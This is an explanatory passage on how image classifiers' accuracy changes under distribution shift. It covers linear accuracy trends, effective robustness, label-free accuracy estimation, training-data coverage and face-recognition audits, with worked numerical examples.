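In a third test, the classifier decides whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the new patches come from a hospital that stains and scans its slides differently. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. A buyer who knew only the first figure could have predicted almost nothing about how well the model would work at the new hospital.

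### The straight line between old and new accuracy

Miller and colleagues found that in most of their tests, though not on the tissue slides, a model's accuracy on the old source predicted its accuracy on the new one very well. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods that predate modern neural networks to large recent ones. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the points lay close to a straight line. Training a model for longer, or on more images from the old source, moved its point along the line but not off it.

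For the remade ImageNet test, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted is

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in per cent. One widely used network, ResNet-152, scored 78.3% on the old test. The line predicts 66.7% on the new one, and the measured figure was 67.0%.

The line fits even better on axes that are stretched near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change. On the scale that Miller and colleagues used, the step from 98% to 99% is about 11 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The line then accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the remade ImageNet test and 98.4% on the satellite images. On the wildlife pictures, it accounted for 88% among models first trained on ImageNet. Models trained on wildlife alone followed a different line, which accounted for only 54% of the variation between them.

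*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) proposes a reason. Suppose three models are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of the old images, and each is right on every image that a weaker one gets right. Then all three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. A model's accuracy on the new source depends on how large each of these sets is there. If the sets have changed by similar proportions, the three points lie near a line.

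Both conditions matter. If the layers at the new source make up 50%, 40% and 0% of the images, the models score 50%, 90% and 90%, which is far from a line. If the models don't form layers because each fails on different images, even a modest shift can scatter the points. Real ImageNet models come close to forming layers. Mania and Sra compared every pair among 66 of them. The images that only the weaker model classified correctly made up less than 9% of the total in every pair, and less than 5% in about three-quarters of the pairs.

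Each pair of sources has its own line. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, the slope was 1.69 instead of 1.11. Drawing a line requires testing several models on labelled images from the new source. Once a company has done this for a site, it can use a new classifier version's result on the old test alone to predict how that version will perform there. But it can't use that line to predict how the current version will perform at a site where it has tested nothing.

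### Effective robustness

Because better models usually do better on new sources too, a high score on a new source doesn't show that a model copes unusually well with change. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. They call this its effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − b(accuracy on standard data),

where the baseline function b gives the accuracy that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would have on the shifted data.

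Their example compares a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. They don't give a baseline for these invented models, so the table uses the line for the remade ImageNet test, extended slightly because no model in the original comparison reached 90%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on standard images | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on shifted images | 75% | 76% |
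| Drop | 5 points | 14 points |
| Baseline b | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| Effective robustness | +6.4 points | −3.7 points |

B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images. A's accuracy drops much less, but a small drop can also mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. A model that guessed at random on both sets would have no drop. A also has higher effective robustness, because an ordinary model with A's standard accuracy would get only 68.6% of the shifted images right. A is the better model to study for a researcher looking for better training methods, while B is the better choice for someone who will classify only shifted images, if its one-point lead holds up on more images.

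A method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on shifted images. Taori and colleagues tested models on neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. Models trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for one common type of network, these models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network with ordinary training. Among the more accurate models, most of those with the highest effective robustness on new photographs had been trained on much larger collections of images.

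The measure is still useful for checking claims that one kind of model is more robust than another. Dünkel and colleagues tested models on images with generated snow, fog and artistic styles, and found that larger versions of a network lost less accuracy. This advantage disappeared once they adjusted for the larger versions' higher accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Where the line fails

On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs, but the scatter remained. Heavily altering the training images reduced the scatter but did not remove it. The linear trend also did not hold for some digital alterations, particularly random noise added to every pixel.

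The relationship can also reverse, with the models that do best on the old source doing worst on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can cause this if the images also contain many irrelevant details. A model can use these details to memorise the wrong labels. This does little harm while the details stay the same, but they may change at a new source, which changes the model's answers.

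### Failures hidden in the average

A line that slopes upwards can also hide a reversal within the new source. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for images on which the models that did better on the old source did worse. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the old source, between 710 and 4,200 for each collection of data.
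2. Record which models classify each new image correctly.
3. Choose how many new images to select. A program then adjusts a weight for each image, between 0 and 1, to make the correlation between the models' old accuracy and their accuracy on the selected images as low as possible.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the selection.

A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one. The table lists the largest selection in each image collection with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

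| New source | Images | Largest selection with a reversed link | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tissue slides, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tissue slides, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Objects from another photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
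| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the images but −0.60 across the selected 55,000. An invented example shows how both can be true.

| | Old source | 7,000 selected new images | Other 3,000 new images | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 50% | 64% |
| Model B | 90% | 66% | 80% | 70% |

Model B is better on both sources as a whole, yet it is worse on seven in ten of the new images.

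Several checks make it unlikely that the program found the reversed link by chance, as such a search might in any data. The reversal held for models that the program had not used and, more weakly, for different families of network. Randomly selecting the same number of images kept the strong positive correlation. Selecting the images that most models got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the method does more than pick out hard or mislabelled pictures. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to misleading cues that improve accuracy on the old source but reduce it on the new one.

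The checks tested new models on the same images, so they don't show that a new batch of X-rays would contain the same share. The correlation shows that better models tend to do worse on the selected images, but not by how many points. The difference could be a fraction of a point or twenty points.

It is also difficult to turn the selected images into a cell of the map. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was only modestly more common among the selected X-rays than overall (68% compared with 61%). The researchers had too little information about the tissue slides to describe that selection at all. A tester who knows that such a set of images exists may still be unable to tell whether the next patient's image belongs to it.

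The reversal didn't appear when the researchers tested vision-language models without training them on the old source. Across the collections, the weakest correlation on the selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that these models are robust. Both sources may have been new to the models, or the models may have seen both, since many of the images are public.

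### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Labels from a new site can be slow and expensive to get, especially if a doctor has to supply them, while unlabelled images are often plentiful. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from the model's answers alone.

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest of these is the model's confidence in its answer. With perfect calibration, the model would be right on 80% of the images to which it gave 0.8, and its average confidence would equal its accuracy. In practice, confidence is usually too high. Medical image models are often overconfident even when they are wrong, as *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) points out. A common method therefore uses a threshold:

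1. Run the model on labelled images from the old source and note its error rate and its confidence in each answer.
2. Find the confidence below which the share of old images equals that error rate.
3. Run the model on unlabelled images from the new source. The share that falls below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 old images wrong, and its confidence is below 0.62 on 100 of the 1,000, though not necessarily the same 100. At the new site, its confidence is below 0.62 on 460 of 2,000 images, so the estimated error rate is 23%. This estimate assumes that the number of images below the threshold still equals the number of errors at the new site.

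*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for estimating a classifier's accuracy across 18 tests. Estimates from average confidence were off by a mean of 12.3 percentage points, and those from a threshold by 8.5 points. The threshold method's error was about 2.5 points on new photographs of ImageNet categories and on satellite images, but 10 to 11 points in four tests where the subgroups within each category changed.

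The researchers' own method also uses predictions from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and had an average error of 6.5 points. When they replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the error rose only to 8.1 points, so CLIP contributes fairly little. The researchers also assume that the correct label for a given image is the same at both sites. If two hospitals define "abnormal" differently, the model's confidence can't reflect the difference.

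A single threshold also treats all categories alike, but Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, show that the same confidence can mean different chances of being right for two categories. This matters a lot for a classifier trained on few examples of a rare disease. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore fit a separate correction for each category the model predicts. In tests on two sets of digitally altered pictures and on photographs of skin lesions from seven outside collections, these corrections reduced the average error of the threshold method from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and that of a refined version from 4.5 to 2.9.

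Other figures were much harder to estimate than accuracy. Even with separate corrections, estimates of sensitivity, the share of a category's images that the model finds, were wrong by 15 points on average, so a hospital can't rely on them to predict how many tumours a classifier will miss. Estimates of accuracy were also wrong by 21.7 points when one test set contained only the two rarest categories.

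### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Another approach compares the answers of several models. If two copies of a network, trained from different random starting points, disagree on 10% of the images from the old source, each is often wrong on about 10% of them. The simplest method assumes that this also holds at the new site and takes the rate of disagreement there as the error rate. In the comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues, its estimates were off by 14.9 points on average. One weakness is that models can agree on the same wrong answer.

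*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) introduced another version, based on the finding that agreement between models tends to follow nearly the same line as accuracy. It works as follows:

1. Train several models on the old source.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two models give the same answer on the old images and how often on the new ones. This needs no labels.
3. Fit a line through the results for all the pairs.
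4. Use that line to convert a model's accuracy on the old source into an estimate for the new one.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of the old images and 80% of the new ones, another pair agrees on 80% and 66%, and the other pairs lie on the same line. The line is then new = 1.4 × old − 46, and a model with 85% accuracy on the old source should have about 73% on the new one. The method assumes that accuracy on the two sources also follows a line, and that this line is the same as the one for agreement. It also needs several models trained on the same data, so the company that made a classifier can use it more easily than a customer who has only the finished product.

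In *ODP-Bench* (2025), Yu, Li and colleagues applied ten label-free methods to 1,444 models and 29 test sets, using rank correlation to check whether each method put the models in the right order of accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means the models with the highest estimated accuracy tended to be the least accurate.

| New images | Confidence threshold | Agreement line |
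|---|---|---|
| Remade ImageNet test | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Wildlife at new camera sites | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Worst subgroup in a set of chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Both methods work best on tests where accuracy on the new images, plotted against accuracy on the original ones, forms a clear line. On the tissue slides, where accuracy on the original images is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, the agreement method was misleading. Yu and colleagues also found that many of the methods did well on digitally corrupted pictures, which earlier researchers had most often used to test them. Anyone who relies on those tests will expect too much of the methods in a real hospital.

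The poor results on subgroups are probably due to misleading cues in the training data. In one collection of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people in the training images are women, and models trained on it tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. If every model has learned the same cue, neither low confidence nor disagreement between models will reveal the error.

A buyer choosing between models may need only their ranking, although even the best model could be too inaccurate to use. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals with a correlation of up to 0.943. At 0.943, only one pair of adjacent models is in the wrong order.

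### An upper limit on the error rate

Label-free estimates often overstate a model's accuracy when the shift is large, as Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD*. They instead calculate an upper limit on the error rate. Their method trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the classifier on the old images and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. The limit is the sum of the classifier's error rate on the old images, the extra disagreement on the new images, and an allowance for chance.

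Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of the old images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old images and 20% of the new ones. With 10,000 images from each source and 95% confidence, the allowance for chance is 2.7 points, so the limit is 5 + (20 − 2) + 2.7 = 25.7%. Mishra and Liu lower the limit further by not pushing the critic to disagree on new images that resemble the old ones.

The limit holds only if the true labels are at least as favourable to the classifier as the critic's answers, and if the same labelling rule fits both sources. It can be enough to approve a use that tolerates a 30% error rate, but not the delivery robot, whose operator accepts at most 5%.

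### What a few labels are worth

Labelling even a small random sample often gives a better estimate than these methods do. If a classifier's true accuracy is 75%, an estimate from 17 independent labelled images will be off by about 8.5 points on average, the same error as the confidence threshold had in the comparison of 18 tests. About 28 images match the 6.5-point error of the method that uses CLIP. The threshold replaces as many as 190 labels only where it works unusually well, with an error of 2.5 points. With 300 labels, the 95% interval is about 5 points on either side of the estimate.

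Measuring accuracy on a labelled sample also doesn't depend on how the new source differs from the old one. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that the same number of fresh labelled images is enough for a given precision on any distribution. That number grows with the square of the precision, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. The paper also proves that measuring a classifier's error rate requires a minimum number of labelled examples, however many unlabelled ones the tester has.

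### When to reuse a map at a new source

A tester can reuse an accuracy map if the new source differs only in how often each cell occurs. The tester reweights the cells to match the new source, then checks the predicted overall accuracy against a random sample of labelled images from that source.

For the day-and-night classifier from the first section, the map predicts 82.8% accuracy in a town where 40% of the images are taken at night. Suppose the tester labels 300 images there and the classifier is right on 222, or 74%. The 95% interval runs from 69% to 79%, which excludes the prediction. If the shares of day and night images are right, accuracy in at least one cell has changed, perhaps because this town has more unlit roads. The tester should measure the cells again, starting with night.

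If the classifier had been right on 246 images, or 82%, the total would have matched the map's estimate. This would support using the map for overall accuracy, but a cell with 5% of the images would supply only about 15 of the 300. A drop in accuracy there could go unnoticed, as could a drop in one cell that is offset by a gain in another. Any cell where an error could injure someone therefore needs its own labelled images from the new site, in the numbers worked out earlier.

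Some changes call for new measurements from the start, such as a different camera or scanner, a hospital that prepares slides in its own way, a subgroup missing from the old test, or a new definition of a category. The tissue slides show that a good score elsewhere may be a poor guide to accuracy after such a change.

Label-free estimates are most useful between these measurements, because software can calculate them every day. A sharp fall in estimated accuracy is a good reason to stop and label some images, but labels are still needed when the estimate is steady, because a classifier can assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

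## How the training data decide where a classifier is reliable

Developers can often guess which cells of a performance map will be weak before testing any, because conditions that appear in few training images have little effect on the network's weights. If weak cells are mostly those with few training images, accuracy should be higher in cells with more of them. Adding images to a cell should also raise its accuracy, and removing them should lower it. These predictions have largely held in tests, mostly on large collections of web images, but some of the exceptions matter to anyone trying to repair a weak cell.

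### Camera settings in 13 image collections

Kotseruba and Tsotsos, who found with their SNAP photographs that classifiers do best near the correct exposure, also examined the camera settings used for the pictures in 13 common image collections, which together list about 1.3 billion images. Many cameras save these settings in the image file as Exif tags. Some images had disappeared from the web and most of the others had lost their tags, so only 44.7 million, or 3.3% of the total, still had tags for exposure time, ISO and aperture.

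In these images, the settings clustered around a few values, such as ISO 100, 200 and 400 and exposures of 1/30, 1/60 and 1/125 second. Photographers left the exposure at least partly to the camera in 72% of them, so most are probably well exposed. The exposure values also suggest that most show well-lit rooms or outdoor scenes. The exposures at which classifiers are weak therefore seem to be rare in training. The network that did best on nearly black and nearly white pictures was trained on part of LAION, a web collection with a wider range of exposures than the other datasets. This fits the claim about coverage but doesn't prove it, since a very dark photograph also contains less information.

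The survey also shows how hard it is to audit training coverage.

| Collection | Images | Share with all three tags |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC15M (from Flickr) | 15.4 million | 61.6% |
| WIT (from Wikipedia) | 26.5 million | 45.7% |
| ImageNet | 1.6 million | 3.8% |
| COYO (from the web) | 747 million | 2.1% |
| LAION-400M (from the web) | 413.6 million | 1.4% |
| Wukong (from the web) | 101.4 million | 0.1% |

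YFCC15M and WIT hold about 3% of all the images but supply 48% of those with tags. An auditor who counted long exposures among the tagged images would therefore learn mostly about photographs on Flickr and Wikipedia. The tags also record the camera's settings rather than the light on the scene, so exposure value indicates the light only if the photographer exposed the picture correctly and didn't use a flash. Developers who collect their own images should keep the tags and record the light level separately.

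### Accuracy and the number of training images

What a picture shows is easier to count than how someone took it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as animals, objects and scenes, appeared in web training sets. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on those sets. Each time the number of training images of a concept grew tenfold, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount:

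accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of images and a and b depend on the model and the task. Suppose b is 10 points and a concept with 1,000 images has 40% accuracy. Reaching 50% takes 9,000 more images, and going from 50% to 60% takes another 90,000. A developer with a fixed budget will therefore usually gain more by adding images to thin cells than to well-covered ones. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100%.

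Classifiers might do better on common concepts only because test images of those concepts resemble more of the training images. Udandarao and colleagues tested this by removing the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million, and the trend remained. It also appeared in a collection of generated images and captions. Rare things may still be harder to recognise for other reasons, as when a rare bird looks almost the same as a common one. Experiments that change the training set and keep the test fixed avoid this problem.

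### Removing and adding whole kinds of image

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested what happens when a CLIP model is trained without drawings, paintings or other renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained a program to sort the rest. At a strict setting, the program picked out 57 million images as natural photographs, and about 98% of its picks were correct. They then trained the same kind of model on different sets of 57 million images.

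| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. The model trained only on photographs still did far better than chance on renditions, so some of what it learned carried over.

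Training on more photographs didn't solve the problem. On most of the rendition tests, models trained only on photographs had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random web images, whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million. These models are small by current standards, and the experiment can't show how large the difference in accuracy would be for the biggest ones.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, asked whether a model needs training examples of every object in a new style or only some. They divided the objects in a test into two groups, A and B, and measured accuracy on sketches of group B. Every model's training data included photographs of both groups. "Other styles" in the table means clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles.

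| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of group B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of group A | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects outside the test | 27.1% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of group A | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of objects outside the test | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches of both groups | 44.3% |

Variety in the training data helped a great deal even without sketches, but adding sketches of the tested objects gave the best result. Adding sketches of group A made the model slightly worse on group B. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If every training sketch shows an object from group A, the model can learn that sketches are always of group A. Sketches of objects outside the test helped because this shortcut couldn't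 lead to a wrong answer in the test.

The same could happen with a weak night cell. A developer who adds thousands of night photographs of cars, and none of pedestrians, may train the classifier to label dark pictures as cars. New images of a condition should therefore include every category the classifier has to tell apart under that condition.

Training on more styles did not always help. Accuracy on doodles stayed poor even when the model had trained on all the other styles, and adding certain styles slightly reduced accuracy on others.

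### Data and training method as sources of robustness

When CLIP appeared in 2021, it handled new kinds of image much better than classifiers trained on ImageNet. It differed from them in several ways, including its use of captions, its loss function, and the size and content of its training set. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes experiments that varied these one at a time. Captions, loss function and size explained little of the advantage, but changing the source of the images from ImageNet to YFCC, a collection from Flickr, made a substantial difference.

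A year later, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, questioned how researchers had measured the advantage. Most had calculated effective robustness using accuracy on ImageNet alone as the baseline, which is fair for a model trained on ImageNet. But a model trained on web images learns from a different distribution, so its ImageNet score can understate its general performance and make its score on shifted images look surprisingly high.

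Shi and colleagues built a second baseline test from held-out YFCC images. When they used it alone, the result reversed, and the ImageNet models looked more robust. They therefore predicted accuracy from both baselines:

logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b,

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two baseline tests, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the researchers fitted w₁, w₂ and b to about a hundred models. They did the same for LAION. The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 6.0 points to 0.0, and that of the YFCC models from 2.6 to 0.8. On one set of renditions, the ImageNet baseline explained only 22% of the variation between ImageNet and LAION models, while the two baselines together explained 98%.

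The models' accuracy on shifted images didn't change. A LAION model still recognises more drawings than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score, so it is still the better choice for classifying drawings. But we can predict this advantage from its accuracy on both kinds of ordinary image, without assuming that it has a special ability to cope with change.

The training method still seems to matter somewhat. Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of images. Both gained from variety, but CLIP was consistently more robust. Shi and colleagues also tested LAION models that had been trained further on ImageNet and then averaged with their earlier weights. These kept 4.7 points of effective robustness on average, although the researchers were unsure what to count as their training data. Their method also requires knowing what a model was trained on,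 so it can't settle the question for commercial models with secret training data. On the present evidence, a developer with a weak cell should look at the data first.

### What happened when companies retrained

The three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru criticised in *Gender Shades* provide a test outside the laboratory, because they all soon released new versions of their programs for labelling faces as male or female. IBM said its new version used different training data. According to Quartz, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own test set, which it had modelled on the original. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data, collected more images with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier itself. It reported up to 20 times fewer errors on people with darker skin.

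In August 2018, an independent follow-up audit tested the new versions on the original portraits, which the companies had not received. It also covered two companies that the first study had left out.

| Program | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

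The auditors found that IBM's error rate had halved but was still nearly five times the company's own figure. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted the more likely answer for every face the program detected. A low error rate on confident answers is useful only if the customer also knows how many faces get less confident answers and has another way to handle them.

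These results show that companies can repair a weak cell within months. How much of the improvement came from data is unclear, because Microsoft also changed its classifier and the companies didn't publish their training sets.

The repairs were also narrow. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among four groups (lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women).

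| Program | Gap in labelling sex | Gap in estimating age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.3 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Earlier audits had criticised Microsoft and Amazon for errors in labelling sex, and the gap on that task had almost disappeared. Both were still much less accurate at estimating the age of darker-skinned women. With only 20 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap. A customer therefore can't assume that fixing one task also fixes another, even for the same faces.

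Collecting more images of faces can harm the people it is meant to help. Raji and colleagues point out that IBM built a more varied dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

### Where more training data stops helping

Darkness can remove the information a classifier needs. Suppose a patch of the sensor receives 11,000 photons from a coat, or 10,000 from the wall behind it. Each count varies randomly by about 100, so the difference of 1,000 is easy to detect. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are about 110 and 100, and each typically varies by about 10. If brightness is the only cue and coats and walls are equally common, the best possible rule is to guess "coat" above 105, which is wrong about three times in ten. More training images can't lower that error rate, because the limit comes from the amount of light collected, which a lamp or a longer exposure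 can increase.

Training a classifier on increasing amounts of data is a better way to estimate the highest accuracy it can reach in poor light than judging the pictures by eye, since the best networks in the SNAP tests recognised objects in photographs that looked black to people. Suppose accuracy at night is 60% with 1,000 night images, 66% with 2,000 and 69% with 4,000. If each doubling keeps adding half the previous gain, accuracy will approach 72% but never exceed it, however many photographs the developer adds.

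Wrong labels also limit reliability, and they can be more common for some groups. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 20% of ill women and 5% of ill men, and their diagnoses serve as the labels. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would repeat the doctors' mistakes, and training it on more X-rays labeled the same way would not correct them. If the test labels came from the same doctors, the map would show no errors for either sex. Hanna Wallach, a researcher at Microsoft, makes the general point that systems trained to imitate decisions in a biased society will reproduce its biases.

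Equal numbers of training images don't guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose accuracy for two groups rises by 10 points (b in the formula) with each tenfold increase in training images, but 1,000 images give 40% accuracy for one group and 30% for the other. The second group then needs 10,000 images to reach 40%. Training images also have to resemble the images the classifier will be used on. Many classifiers that Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested recognised fewer than 30% of modern phones because the phones in ImageNet are outdated.

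Improving one cell can also make another worse. In the experiment with renditions, accuracy on photographs fell slightly because drawings replaced photographs. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added drawings without removing anything, accuracy on photographs rose a little. Further training can also make a cell worse. In the SNAP tests, only versions of CLIP without further training on ImageNet recognised modern phones reliably. After any retraining, the tester should measure the whole map again, not just the repaired cell.

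### Measuring training coverage

The simplest measure is the number of training images in each cell. For a large collection, a program has to do the sorting, and its mistakes distort the count. If it correctly flags a share s of the images in a cell and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the true share is

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a program flags 6% of a collection as night scenes, and a check by hand shows that it finds 80% of real night scenes and wrongly flags 2% of the other images. The true share of night scenes is then (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1%. For a very rare condition, most of the flagged images may be mistakes, so someone has to check each one.

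Captions are quicker to search than images but less reliable. Udandarao and colleagues found that many captions named something missing from the picture, and many left out something that was in it. They therefore counted an image only if its caption and an image-tagging program both identified the concept.

Counts of single conditions can miss a rare combination. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured combinations with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

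PMI(a, b) = ln [p(a and b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p is the share of training captions that contain a word or a pair of words. PMI is 0 if two things occur together as often as chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Suppose 5 million of 100 million images show night scenes and 100,000 show wheelchairs. Chance would put 5,000 wheelchairs at night. If there are only 1,000, PMI is ln 0.2, or about −1.6.

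Qu and Xie tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M on 200,000 generated pictures, each pairing an ImageNet object with something else. Its accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of pairs with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how often two things occur together compared with chance, than on the 5% with the highest. The image generator may have rendered unusual pairs poorly, but the researchers also found a 10-point gap when they pasted small pictures of other things into real photographs. The largest model they tested reduced the gap on generated pictures only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) also reports a strong link between the training data and CLIP's success with new combinations.

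Training on pasted pictures reduced the gap on other pasted pictures to 1 point but barely changed it on the generated ones. A developer who edits photographs to add training examples of a rare combination should therefore test the classifier on real photographs of that combination.

A third way to measure coverage is by distance, which doesn't require a name for every condition:

1. Use a network to turn each training and test image into an embedding, as in slice discovery.
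2. For each test image in a cell, find the closest training images of the same category.
3. Average the distances and compare the result with that of a cell known to work well.

A large average distance from the training images suggests thin coverage, but a few close matches can matter less than the general mix of images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images most similar to several test sets, and CLIP still did well. They later found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. The tester should therefore also count the training images within a moderate distance.

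*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) proposes measuring how closely an image's embedding matches the text embedding of its correct label. This measure predicted success on new kinds of image better than similarity to the training images did. However, using it is close to testing the model itself, because CLIP classifies an image by choosing the label with the closest embedding. The measure also requires labelled images.

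Customers usually can't check how often a condition appears in a commercial model's training images, but public collections may give a rough idea. Udandarao and colleagues found that different web collections tend to have the same common and rare concepts. Qu and Xie found that word pairs in LAION-400M helped to predict the accuracy of a model built on OpenAI's version of CLIP, whose training data are secret. Conditions that are rare in LAION are therefore a sensible place to start testing.

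### Gaps that the test set shares

Developers often split one collection at random into training and test images, so a condition that is rare in one set is rare in the other. Suppose 200 photographs in a collection of a million show a person from the side at night. If a fifth of the collection goes to the test set, about 160 of these end up in training and 40 in the test. The tester then has few images for checking a condition that the classifier has had little chance to learn. Even if the classifier gets all 40 right, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate extends to 8.8%. A random test set would need about 1.5 million photographs to include 299 such images.

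When the training and test data underrepresent the same group, the overall score can also hide a serious failure on that group. According to Quartz, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the images in IJB-A, a widely used collection of faces. If IBM's 2017 program failed on 34.7% of those images, its overall accuracy on IJB-A would fall by only 1.5 percentage points.

A second collection from the web may not help, because it probably has many of the same gaps. The tester should instead collect images for each cell of the map, however rare they are online. Udandarao and colleagues built a test, *Let It Wag!*, from concepts rare in web training sets. Models did markedly worse on it, including those trained on private collections.

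A test set designed to differ from a model's training data can also contain kinds of image that the model was trained on. Researchers designed several sets of sketches and paintings to test ImageNet classifiers on unfamiliar images, but at least 7.9% of the images in the web collection that Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined were such renditions. A high score on these sets from a model trained on that collection is good evidence that it can recognise sketches, but poor evidence that it will perform well in a condition missing from its training data, such as fog on a railway line.

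## Recognising when an image lies outside the tested conditions

The delivery robot's operator decided to rely on its front camera above 2,000 lux and not to use it below 1 lux. That decision protects people only if the robot or its supervisor can determine the current light level. The robot must also detect images that belong in no cell of the map, such as those taken in a sandstorm if it was never tested in one.

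### Three regions and what to do in each

Hodge and colleagues divide the problem into three nested regions. The largest is everything the system could meet in the real world, the second is the operating domain, and the smallest is the part of that domain the model has learned. The examples in the table come from their European road-sign reader, described in the first section.

| Where the image lies | Example | What should happen |
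|---|---|---|
| Outside the operating domain | A Chinese road sign | Stop relying on the classifier; move to a safe state or hand over to a person |
| Inside the domain but poorly learned | A rare sign with few training images | Slow down or use another source of information; save the image for labelling |
| Inside the domain and learned | A common sign | Use the answer, with the error rate from the map |

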